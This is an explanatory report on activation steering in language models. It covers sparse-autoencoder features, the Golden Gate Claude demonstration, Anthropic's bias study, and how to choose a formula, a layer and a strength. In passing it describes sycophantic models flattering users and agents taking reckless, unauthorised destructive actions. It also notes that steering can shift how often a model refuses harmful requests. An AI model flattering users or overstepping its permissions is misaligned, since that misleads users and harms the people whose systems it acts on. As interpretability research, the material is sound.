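# Boosting internal features of language models: how it is done and what else it changes

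## What boosting a feature means

Boosting a feature is a way of changing what a language model does by editing the numbers inside it while it runs. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into long lists of numbers. Some patterns in those numbers, called features, correspond to recognisable things such as a topic, a tone or a trait like caution. Once an engineer has located a feature, strengthening it tends to shift the output towards what it represents. Weakening it, called suppression, tends to shift the output the other way. This appeals to people who want to correct a fault because the edit takes little computation and usually needs no retraining. But other behaviours may shift too, including some that nobody thought to check.

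Researchers usually call this activation steering or feature steering. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) named the wider family of methods activation engineering in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Boosting a feature is unrelated to gradient boosting, an older machine learning method that combines many weak predictors into a strong one.

### The residual stream

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, a model from 2020). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a second part, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.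 It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A language model keeps a running vector for each token, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in, so the stream equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream itself does no processing, and whatever a layer adds stays there for later layers to read unless one of them removes it.

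Boosting is possible because every layer already adds a vector to the stream. An engineer can add another vector halfway through the model, and the later layers process it along with everything else in the stream. The numbers in the stream are part of the model's activations, which change with every input. Boosting changes these activations but leaves the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed, the same.

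### Concepts as directions

The residual stream of GPT-2-XL holds 1,600 numbers per token, so its activations for each token can be treated as a point in a 1,600-dimensional space. Moving in a given direction changes these numbers in fixed proportions, raising some, lowering others and leaving most almost unchanged. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, called a feature, and the further the activations lie along it, the more strongly the concept is present.

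The superposition hypothesis explains why no single number in a model stands for caution. A space with many dimensions can contain a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) start from the hypothesis that networks use these directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. If so, a single number contributes to many features and means little alone. Anthropic's brochure *Unlocking AI understanding* compares this to the alphabet, where most letters mean nothing until they form words.

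*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak one, that some are. Days of the week are a standard counterexample to the strong version because some models arrange them in a circle, and a straight line cannot run through the week and return to Monday. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for models of this type. It also reports that researchers have repeatedly found single vectors that predict sentiment, truthfulness or refusal, and that pushing activations along these vectors changes the corresponding behaviour, often in proportion to the push over a useful range. Boosting needs only the weak version, as long as the concept of interest is one of the linear ones. According to the survey, evidence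 about one feature does not establish whether another is linear, so an engineer has to check each one.

### Two ways to find a direction

The method that takes less compute is subtraction. Turner and colleagues ran GPT-2-XL on the prompt "Love" and then on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer each time, and subtracted the second set from the first. The result is a steering vector, which is added to the residual stream to boost a feature. When they added it, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

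A single pair of prompts carries a good deal of noise, since the two differ in more ways than the intended one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over many pairs. Each pair consisted of one multiple-choice question in two copies, which differed only in the answer letter at the end: one letter stood for the behaviour of interest, the other for its opposite. With *a*(*p*, +) and *a*(*p*, −) for the activations at the answer letter in the two copies of question *p*, and *N* for the number of questions, the steering vector is

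*v* = (1/*N*) × Σ [ *a*(*p*, +) − *a*(*p*, −) ]

Both copies of the question have the same subject, so subtracting one from the other cancels it out, and the average difference should represent the behaviour. Making such a vector took less than five minutes on a single graphics processor. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) describes this difference of means as the most widely used method.

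Adding or subtracting a feature's vector works unevenly. On held-out questions about hallucination (inventing facts), Llama 2 13B Chat gave the hallucinating answer an average probability of 0.54. Adding the hallucination vector once raised this to 0.78, and subtracting it once lowered it to 0.42. Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the corresponding score from 0.63 to 0.56, as intended, but adding it also lowered the score slightly, to 0.60. On open-ended questions, with GPT-4 as the judge, Panickssery and colleagues report that all seven behaviours they tried moved in the intended direction.

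Subtraction requires that someone name the concept in advance and write examples of it. The other method starts from the activations and finds out what is in them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which engineers train to rebuild the first network's activations out of a small number of parts. Its first half turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of feature values *f*, most of them zero, and its second half uses the list to reconstruct the original:

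*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is the direction of one feature and *b* is a constant. Training penalises reconstruction errors and large feature values, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation from few features. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

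The features have no names, so a researcher who wants one for a given concept typically gives the model a sentence about it, sees which features activate, and reads other texts that activate them. The set of features is also incomplete. Around 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never activated over a sample of ten million tokens, and although Sonnet could list every London borough, the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

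Templeton and colleagues also made a rough comparison of the two methods. They took seven concepts for which boosting an SAE feature had worked and built mean-difference vectors from the few examples they had used to find the features. The vectors did about as well for two of the concepts. For the other five, including sycophancy, only the SAE feature gave useful control. The comparison favored the SAE features, because it covered only concepts where they had already worked, and the mean-difference vectors were built from one or two examples per side instead of hundreds. The researchers say that mean-difference vectors may do as well or better with more data.

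### A boost in three numbers

However one has come by the vector, the simplest boost is a sum. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering models towards several values at once, writes it as

*h* ← *h* + *αv*

where *h* is the residual stream at the chosen layer, *v* the steering vector and *α* the strength, a multiplier that the engineer sets. The program repeats the sum for every token it generates.

Suppose a toy model's residual stream has three numbers. Its activations average (3, 1, 1) over a set of cautious replies and (1, 2, 1) over matching reckless replies. The difference, (2, −1, 0), is the steering vector for caution. If the stream holds (1, 4, 2) at the chosen layer while the model processes a user's request, boosting caution with a strength of 1 adds the vector to give (3, 3, 2), which the remaining layers then process.

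We measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying each number in the stream by the corresponding number in the feature's direction and adding up the products. We can give the toy model two more features, one for formality and one for French, with invented directions.

| | Before the boost | After the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | (1, 4, 2) | (3, 3, 2) |
| Caution, direction (2, −1, 0) | −2 | 3 |
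| Formality, direction (1, 1, 0) | 5 | 6 |
| French, direction (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Caution has gone up by 5, as intended. French has not changed, because its direction is at right angles to the one the engineer added. Formality has unintentionally gone up by 1, because its direction overlaps a little with that of caution. In a real model with more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so some unintended change of this kind is unavoidable.

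The arithmetic describes only the layer where the boost is added. Later layers are nonlinear, so the boost's effect on them depends on what else is in the stream. As *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, the same fixed vector can therefore affect the output differently in different contexts. A small leak may or may not change the model's answer.

### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known boost to date had no practical purpose. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. In an experiment for their paper of 21 May 2024, they clamped this feature, holding it at ten times the highest value they had seen it take, whatever the input. The model began to describe itself as the bridge.

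Later that week the company put a model with the amplified feature on its public website for 24 hours. Researchers had done similar things before. In 2023, for example, Turner and colleagues made GPT-2-XL mention weddings in more than 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% without the boost. But this was probably the first time the public could talk to a boosted chatbot. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, gives some typical replies. Asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) explained that Anthropic had "boosted" the feature and reported that a request for chocolate-covered pretzels produced a recipe with bridge bricks and a gallon of seawater.

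Anthropic stressed that nobody had told the model to play a part or fine-tuned it on extra data, and called the edit "a precise, surgical change". That is a fair description of the change to the activations, but it fits the behaviour less well, since a person who asked about pretzels got an answer about masonry. These examples are anecdotes, with no count of how often the answers went wrong, but they show that boosting a single well-identified feature can alter replies on unrelated subjects.

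### Faults and side effects

In practical use, engineers boost features to reduce faults such as social bias, invented facts, sycophancy and reckless actions. A model shows social bias when it judges or describes people differently because of traits such as sex, ethnicity or religion. It invents a fact when it presents a false statement as true. A sycophantic model agrees with or flatters the user even when this makes its answer less accurate. Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B what it thought of eating only dessert at every meal. The model called this a great idea when they added the sycophancy vector, and advised a balanced diet when they subtracted it. Reckless actions become possible when a model works as an agent, running commands, editing files or sending messages on someone's behalf, and takes a destructive or unauthorised step without checking first.

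A side effect, which some researchers call an off-target effect, is a change in any behaviour other than the one the engineer set out to change. Examples include clumsier prose, lower exam scores, a shift in another trait, and more or fewer refusals of harmful requests. Identifying a side effect requires the engineer to have stated the target. If boosting caution stops an agent from deleting files and also makes it ask more questions, the extra questions are a side effect only if the engineer's sole aim was to stop the deletions.

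Side effects are not always harmful. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) used a hallucination vector during training and found that three models afterwards complied with far fewer harmful requests. The models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed, so testing knowledge alone would not have revealed this effect.

In the same experiment, Tang and colleagues *added* the hallucination vector to get *less* hallucination, which regularly confuses newcomers. While a model generates text, an engineer adds a feature she wants more of, such as caution, or subtracts one she wants less of, such as sycophancy. In preventative steering, she instead boosts the unwanted trait during fine-tuning (further training on new data) and removes the boost before anyone uses the model. The vector is usually a persona vector, a steering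 vector for a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that if the data would pull the model towards the trait, and the boost already supplies it, the weights don't have to change to produce it.

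## Choosing the feature: why its label does not settle its effect

In 2024 Anthropic boosted a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" in one of its models, and the model's gender bias score went up. The label fairly described the texts on which the feature fires (has a value above zero). But the effect of a boost depends on how adding more of the feature's direction to the residual stream changes what the later layers compute, and nobody had measured that when the feature got its label.

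### Where labels come from

An autoencoder with millions of features has too many for people to label by hand, so researchers use a second language model to label them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran ten million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they showed Llama 3.1 70B forty snippets of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for a short description. One feature fired on phrases such as "will return to", "circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and its label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". To score a label, they gave it to another model with a mixture of snippets and asked it to pick out the ones on which the feature fired. Labelling costs about $200 per million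 features.

This procedure never changes the model's activations. A high score means that the label predicts where the feature fires on new text, which is a correlation between the feature and the input. The autoencoder's training also doesn't account for how later layers use a feature's direction, so there is no strong reason to expect the label to predict the effect of a boost.

Such labels also name a topic without indicating the stance a text takes on it. A feature that fires both on texts that condemn sexism and on texts that display it will get a label about gender bias, which doesn't show whether boosting the feature will make the model's answers more or less biased. Similarly, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that researchers match directions to concepts by the size of their similarity and ignore its sign. A direction and its exact opposite therefore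 match equally well, although adding one cancels the other.

### The October 2024 bias study

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether features' labels predict their effects in Claude 3 Sonnet, using the 34-million-feature autoencoder that also contained the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The researchers picked 29 features by their labels, most of them related to social bias or politics, and ran each through two bias tests and two capability tests. BBQ, a set of questions about people, gives bias scores on nine dimensions such as age, religion and disability. The other bias test covers opinions on abortion and immigration. The capability tests were MMLU and PubMedQA, a test of biomedical knowledge. All the questions were multiple choice, and the researchers sampled 10 answers to each to estimate the model's probabilities. They varied the strength, which they call the steering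 factor, from −20 to 20, with negative values suppressing the feature.

Between −5 and 5, MMLU accuracy held up fairly well for all 29 features, and outside that range it dropped sharply. PubMedQA accuracy followed much the same pattern. The researchers had not expected so many features to share one range. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) shows how the text changed as the "gender bias awareness" feature went up. The model had to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". With no boost, it offered several endings, some with "she" and one with "he". At 5, it gave a single ending with "she" and added that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, its answer strayed from the nurse into a rambling passage about men in elementary teaching.

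The researchers therefore looked for changes in bias only at factors between −5 and 5. The table lists the main changes as the factor increased over this range.

| Feature | Measure | Change from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | up 10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | up 13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | up 50% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | up 21.6% |
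| Immigrants taking jobs | Anti-immigration answers | changed by 3.9% |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | down 47% |
| Left-wing ideologies | Anti-immigration answers | from 25% to nearly 0% |
| Political neutrality | Anti-abortion answers | from 32% to 50% |
| Political neutrality | Anti-immigration answers | up 24% |

Some labels correctly predicted the effect of boosting. Boosting the pro-life feature produced more anti-abortion answers, and boosting the left-wing feature produced fewer. But an engineer who boosted the gender feature to reduce bias would have seen measured bias rise. Anthropic suggests that the boosted model may have focused on gender so much that its answers scored as more biased on BBQ. That would not explain why age bias rose even more, since the feature doesn't necessarily fire on texts about age bias.

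The pro-life feature doesn't appear to fire on texts about immigration, yet it moved the immigration answers more than five times as far as the immigration feature, which does. This may be partly because the immigration feature's label is narrow (foreigners taking jobs from native workers). The researchers also suspect underlying correlations between the concepts. This seems plausible, since opposition to abortion and to immigration often go together in American politics, and a model trained on American text could well have learned the link.

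Boosting either of two features, labelled "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", tended to lower the bias score on all nine BBQ dimensions. Raising the second from 0 to 5 cut age bias by 17%, disability bias by 7% and the overall bias score by about 3%. This left accuracy on BBQ intact, whereas boosting the first feature reduced it slightly. Boosting the political neutrality feature in the table made the model choose anti-immigration answers more often, though its label is so similar that an engineer could not have told these features apart by their labels alone.

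Anthropic lists several weaknesses in the study. Multiple-choice tests cover a narrow part of what a chatbot does. Ten samples per question give noisy estimates, as the fluctuations around a factor of 0 show, so the smaller changes, such as the 3.9% for the immigration feature, are weak evidence. The boost applied to the user's question as well as the model's reply, so it may have altered how the model processed the question. The study also covered only 29 of 34 million features.

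Some of the spillover may have little to do with boosting. Durmus also told the model, without boosting, what view of abortion to hold and then asked it about immigration. The share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51% depending on the instruction, so the two subjects are evidently linked in the model whether it is steered by boosting or by instructions.

### Features that respond and features that act

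Differences in what features do partly explain the mismatch. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text the model is reading, from output features, which mainly affect what it writes. To tell the two apart, they multiply a feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses at the end to turn activations into next-token scores, and list the 20 tokens whose scores the direction raises most. If the feature also fires on those tokens, it has a high input score.

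The output score requires a boost. The researchers give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplify the feature strongly, and find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens among the model's predictions. If that token has probability *p* and rank *r* in a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens, they compute

*P* = (1 − *r*/|*V*|) × *p*

and the output score is *P* with the boost minus *P* without it. This takes one run of the model per feature, since the neutral opening gives the listed tokens almost no probability to begin with.

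A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, activates on the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Boosting it moderately had no visible effect on the topic, and boosting it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When the researchers boosted it, the model continued "She saw" with text about a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess. Across 100 random features from every layer, high input scores clustered in the first half of the model and high output scores in the last third, and few features scored high on both.

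Discarding features with low output scores improved steering, though by less than the reported factor of two to three. That factor compares the filtered features with scores published in the AxBench paper, which introduced a benchmark on which a judge model rates steered text from 0 to 2. Arad and colleagues got better scores than the published ones even without filtering. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the strictest filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The method also assumes that a concept shows up as particular words. This is reasonable for a concept like hair, but it is less clear how the method would find a feature for caution or neutrality, which a model can express in almost any words.

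*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) had a model label features based on which tokens became more or less likely when the feature was boosted. One feature fires on texts about business competition and promotes the idea of war, so boosting it in those contexts produces phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". To test the labels, the researchers boosted three features separately and asked a judge model which of the three resulting sets of text matched a given label. With ordinary labels for features in Gemma 2's residual stream, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Labels based on the tokens whose probability changed raised this to 55%. The ordinary labels were better at predicting where a feature fires, and combining both kinds worked best overall.

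### How much a good label is worth

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three models and scored each on how well its labels predict where its features fire and how well its features steer the model. The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's τ) was 0.298. This means that for two of the autoencoders picked at random, the one with the better labels also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The study compares whole autoencoders, so the result doesn't directly show which feature to choose within one.

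For that choice they propose measuring how much a boost changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, and keeping the features that change it most in either direction. On the same 0-to-2 scale as AxBench, the average steering score in Gemma 2 2B was 0.133 without any selection, 0.233 with the output score and 0.328 with the new measure. The order was the same in the other two models. A large change in confidence only shows that a feature has a strong effect, so the engineer still has to find out whether it is the right one.

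Even thorough testing of where a feature fires is a limited guide to what boosting it will do. For *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts in an autoencoder with 131,072 features. The agents could write test sentences and see which features fired, but they could not boost a candidate before submitting it. Claude Opus 5 rejected one "cat" feature after finding that it also fired on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter". The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 on telling the concept apart from similar-looking text, close to the 98.9 scored by reference features that experts had chosen. On making the model produce the concept, however, the best agent scored 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the reference features.

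How strongly a feature fires doesn't reliably predict its effect either. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a feature that came far down the ranking because it fires weakly on Portuguese text, yet boosting it made the model reply in Portuguese slightly more reliably than boosting the experts' choice did. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found something similar when boosting many features at once. They ranked features by how differently they fire on wanted and unwanted text, took the top 100, and replaced the lower half with random picks from further down the list. Some of these mixtures steered better than the original 100. One likely reason is that autoencoders often split a concept into several near-duplicate features, only some of which fire strongly enough to rank high. Adding the missed near-duplicates improved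 results, mostly by a few percentage points at best.

Labels can still help predict what a feature does. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) reports that, in a self-driving system, the features that respond most to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians also tend to make the car brake when boosted. Perhaps the link is closer there because a driving system has few ways to respond to a stop sign other than stopping. A language model can respond in many ways to a mention of gender bias or of breaking a rule, and boosting some rule-breaking features makes a model refuse.

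### One feature, many effects

So far, this report has treated a feature as having a single effect, which an engineer could measure once and rely on. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) test this with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They take a feature that is active in many contexts, remove it in each one, and record how the model's scores for all possible next tokens change. This gives one vector of changes per context. If the vectors all point roughly the same way, the feature has a consistent effect, which they call a directed ray. They measure this consistency by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of contexts, where 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means no alignment on average.

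Rays were rare. The researchers looked at features involved in recalling which country a city is in, using three autoencoders trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of the features active in enough contexts to analyse, 5 out of 7,715 were rays in the first autoencoder, 14 out of 1,167 in the second and 6 out of 1,750 in the third. A larger share, between 14% and 36%, had effects that varied within a few dimensions. Among features that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, only 3 of 239 were rays. This makes sense because helping to copy "apple" and helping to copy "car" must raise the scores of different tokens.

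For boosting, the result is more a warning than a refutation, because Hoang and colleagues removed features where they were already active. Adding a feature where it is absent, or raising it to several times its normal value, may have different effects. They also studied only one small model at one layer, with at most 64 contexts per feature, and many features fitted none of their categories. Most uses of boosting do not require a feature to have such a consistent effect on tokens. For example, a caution feature that leads an agent to write "wait" in one context and "let me check" in another would fail this test but still be useful. The result does imply that an engineer should try a candidate feature on many prompts like those the model will receive in use, since one neutral opening may not be representative.

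### From shortlist to choice

Searching labels is still the easiest way to narrow millions of features to a few dozen. An engineer can look for the target concept and related ones, including concepts that might work indirectly, as "multiple perspectives" did for age bias. Labels based on a feature's effect on the model's output are worth adding where they exist. The autoencoder's geometry may also help shorten the list. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) finds that how densely similar features crowd around a feature's direction partly predicts how strong a boost it will need, though less well in deep layers.

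A label cannot replace testing, so the engineer next boosts each candidate feature at several strengths and measures the target behaviour. She also suppresses each one, since its effect may be the opposite of what the label suggests. As in Tan and colleagues' benchmark, she uses a random direction of the same size as a control, because any large change to a model's activations can change its answers. With dozens of candidates and noisy tests, one or two will look good by luck, so those that pass need a second test on new questions.

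*ScopeSAE* (2026) picked out features that fire differently on helpful and harmful replies, boosted and suppressed each one, and had GPT-4o compare the new replies with the originals. Boosting the "helpful" features gave the better reply 62.5% of the time, and suppressing them did so 35.0% of the time. Boosting the "harmful" features gave the better reply 35.7% of the time, and suppressing them 62.9%. The averages moved in the expected direction, but more than a third of the comparisons did not, so it would be risky to adopt any one of these features without checking its own results.

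The engineer keeps only the candidates that move the target in the intended direction. If none does, she can try a different layer or build a vector designed to change one feature without changing the others. If she had applied this procedure to the 2024 study to lower bias, she would have kept "gender bias awareness" as a feature to suppress rather than boost, since the gender and age bias scores were both lower at −5 than at 5. She would also have kept "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", and preferred the second because it did not reduce accuracy on BBQ.

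## Boosting while the model generates: form, place and strength

After choosing a feature, an engineer must choose a formula for the boost, a layer, a set of tokens and a strength. Published strengths range from 0.1 to 80, largely because researchers measure strength in different units and boost in different places. A strength copied from one setup to another may therefore have no effect or ruin the text.

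### Three formulas

Addition needs only a steering vector, and most published work uses it. In the simple form given earlier, *h* + *αv*, the effect of a given *α* depends on how long *v* happens to be. *Steering Awareness* (2025), for example, leaves each vector at the length that subtraction produced, so the same *α* can push harder for one concept than for another. A version with a fixed unit is

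*h′* = *h* + *s* × *n* × *v*

where *v* now has length 1, *n* is the typical norm of the residual stream at the chosen layer, and *s* is the strength. The norm of an activation is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. At a strength of 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation.

This unit makes sense only if activations at the same layer have similar norms. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured these norms at the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. In the later layers of its four main models, the standard deviation was at most 8.5% of the mean, and the highest percentage across eight models was 14.6%. Norms vary far more between layers and between models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore replaces *n* with the norm of the activation it is changing.

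Clamping sets a feature to a chosen value:

*h′* = *h* + (*c* − *f*) × *d*

Here *f* is the feature's current value, *c* the value the engineer wants and *d* the feature's direction. Templeton and colleagues split each activation into the part their autoencoder could reconstruct and the remaining error. They changed one feature value in the reconstruction, then added the error back unchanged. The reconstruction explained only 65% of the variance or somewhat more, so dropping the error would have damaged the model before any boost.

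They state the clamp value *c* as a multiple of the highest value the feature reached on the autoencoder's training data, and usually try multiples between −10 and 10. To get interesting results, they typically had to use values that the feature never reaches on ordinary text. They suspect this is because related features normally fire together, whereas a clamp raises only one of them.

Multiplication rescales whatever is already there by a factor *k*:

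*h′* = *h* + (*k* − 1) × *f* × *d*

The table shows the results of adding 5 to a feature, clamping it to 5 and multiplying it by 2, for three starting values.

| Value before | After adding 5 | After clamping to 5 | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Addition suits an engineer who wants more of a trait everywhere but wants to keep the differences between inputs. Clamping sets the feature to a known value, which suits experiments and traits that should stay at a constant level. But clamping lowers the feature wherever it was already above the chosen value, as the bottom row shows. For example, an agent with a caution feature clamped to a moderate value could become less cautious at the most dangerous moment.

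Multiplying a feature's activation has no effect where the feature is inactive, so it should cause fewer side effects on unrelated subjects. It suits a model in which the feature already activates in the right places but too weakly. It won't help if, for example, a caution feature never activates before a deletion, because multiplying zero still gives zero.

Addition can also push activations past their target. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared a fixed-strength boost with two more targeted variants in Qwen3.6-27B. As the strength rose, the fixed boost left activations further from their target, up to a distance of about 50 for honesty and 100 for compassion. The targeted variants stayed within about 15 for honesty and close to zero for compassion. At high strengths, the judge model rated the text from the fixed boost as less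 coherent.

### Which layer

A boost can work only at a layer where the feature exists, and enough layers must follow for it to affect the output. *Selective Steering* (2026) examined the first condition in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by measuring how far harmful and harmless requests lay along one direction. The two groups overlapped near zero in the early layers and fell on opposite sides of zero in the middle layers, and the gap narrowed in the late layers. The paper recommends boosting only at layers where the two groups' averages have opposite signs, and reports that boosting uniformly at every layer makes the text incoherent.

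Most researchers boost at one layer, between halfway and three quarters of the way through the model, a choice based as much on convention as on evidence. Templeton and colleagues used the middle layer, and *Steering Awareness* used a layer about two thirds of the way through. *VERS* (2026), a method for steering models that reason before they answer, used one at about 70%. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) used 75% for every model and lists this as a limitation, since another layer might have given different results.

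Papers disagree about whether boosting at one layer is best. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) cites recent successes with several layers or all of them, and tests seven options in each model: three single layers, three blocks of neighbouring layers, and every layer at once. Strength probably explains part of the disagreement with *Selective Steering*. Boosts at many layers add up in the residual stream, so a strength that is mild when applied at one layer may be far too high when applied at thirty layers.

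At very late layers, boosts can be too strong or too weak. *Look Before You Steer* scaled its boosts by the norm of the residual stream at each layer. In a model with 2 billion parameters, that norm rose from about 75 at layer 22 to 188 at layer 24, so the same settings added a vector about 2.5 times as long, and the text became incoherent. In a model with 9 billion parameters, at 86% of the depth, most features needed a stronger boost than any the researchers had tried. Stating strength as a fraction of the norm makes settings easier to compare, but evidently doesn't guarantee the same effect at every layer.

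### Which tokens

An engineer can boost a feature in the prompt, the response or both. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) tested four choices of where to apply mean-difference vectors, and had to use very different strengths for them because the text became unstable at different strengths. These are the highest strengths it used.

| Tokens boosted | Gemma | Llama |
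|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response | 3 | 3 |
| Whole prompt | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| Response only | 50 | 80 |

The researchers chose these limits for their experiments, so the limits are only a rough guide to where the text broke down. Still, the limit for boosting the whole prompt was at most a tenth of the limit for boosting the response. This is probably because attention lets every new token draw on the whole prompt, so distorting the prompt's activations degrades the entire response. When only the response is boosted, each new token can still draw on the prompt's undistorted activations.

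Boosting only the response is a sensible default when the aim is to change how a model answers without changing how it interprets the question. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) describes this as a common choice. Boosting only the last prompt token applies the change once, just before the answer begins, and it affects later tokens only through attention. Boosting every token is the simplest to program. Templeton and colleagues did this, as did the researchers in Anthropic's 2024 bias study.

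An engineer can be much more selective. *VERS* adds its vector only at paragraph breaks in the model's reasoning, starting from the 256th generated token. For the smallest model, it uses a strength of 1, which makes the added vector as long as the activation. Such a large boost is probably tolerable because so few tokens receive it. Other methods boost only when the input meets some condition, mainly to reduce side effects.

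### Why strength has a ceiling

Before a layer's attention part or its second part does any work, it normalises the residual stream, which means rescaling it to a standard length. What counts for the layer is therefore the proportions of the stream's contents and not their absolute size. Suppose an activation has norm 10 and the engineer adds a vector of length *b* at right angles to it. By Pythagoras the new norm is √(10² + *b*²), and after normalisation the original content has shrunk to

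10 / √(10² + *b*²)

of its former size.

| Length of boost | Strength | New norm | Original content after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 11.2 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1 | 14.1 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 2 | 22.4 | 0.45 |

The original content is still in the stream, but every later layer receives it scaled down. The later layers' own contributions also have less effect, because they stay roughly the same size while the stream has grown. With an enormous boost, a layer would receive little except the steering vector, which is the same whatever the user wrote. This is consistent with what Templeton and colleagues found when they clamped features to about 100 times their maximum: the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

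The engineer can shrink the boosted activation back to its original norm of 10. This restores the relative weight of the later layers' contributions, but not the balance between the boost and the original content. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* found in experiments on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that the norm matters for stability, but it offers no rule for choosing the best norm.

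The dilution figures are calculated by assuming that the boost is at right angles to the stream and that the normalisation step only rescales. They don't measure how much dilution it takes to make the model's text worse. A large boost can also move the stream well outside the range of activations that training text produces, and the later layers are trained only on activations within that range.

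Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn this second cause into a formula. They assume that normal activations lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, and that the rest of the model becomes less reliable as activations move away from it. For a boost of strength *m* they write this reliability as

*D*(*m*) = (1 + (*m* − *m*₀)² / *L*)^(−*p*)

where *m*₀ marks the strength at which the boosted activation meets the surface, and *L* and *p* set how quickly reliability falls away from there. They then test the formula on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using pairs of answers to the same question, one that displays a concept and one that displays its opposite. Preference is how much more probable the first answer is than the second. Utility is the probability of the two answers combined.

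Preference at first rose in proportion to the strength, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. Curves based on the formula explained more than 95% of the variation in most cases. But the researchers did not measure how far activations were from the supposed surface, and each preference curve has nine adjustable numbers, so a close match is weak evidence for the explanation. The utility measure is also strict, since it counts any answer other than the two prepared ones as a failure.

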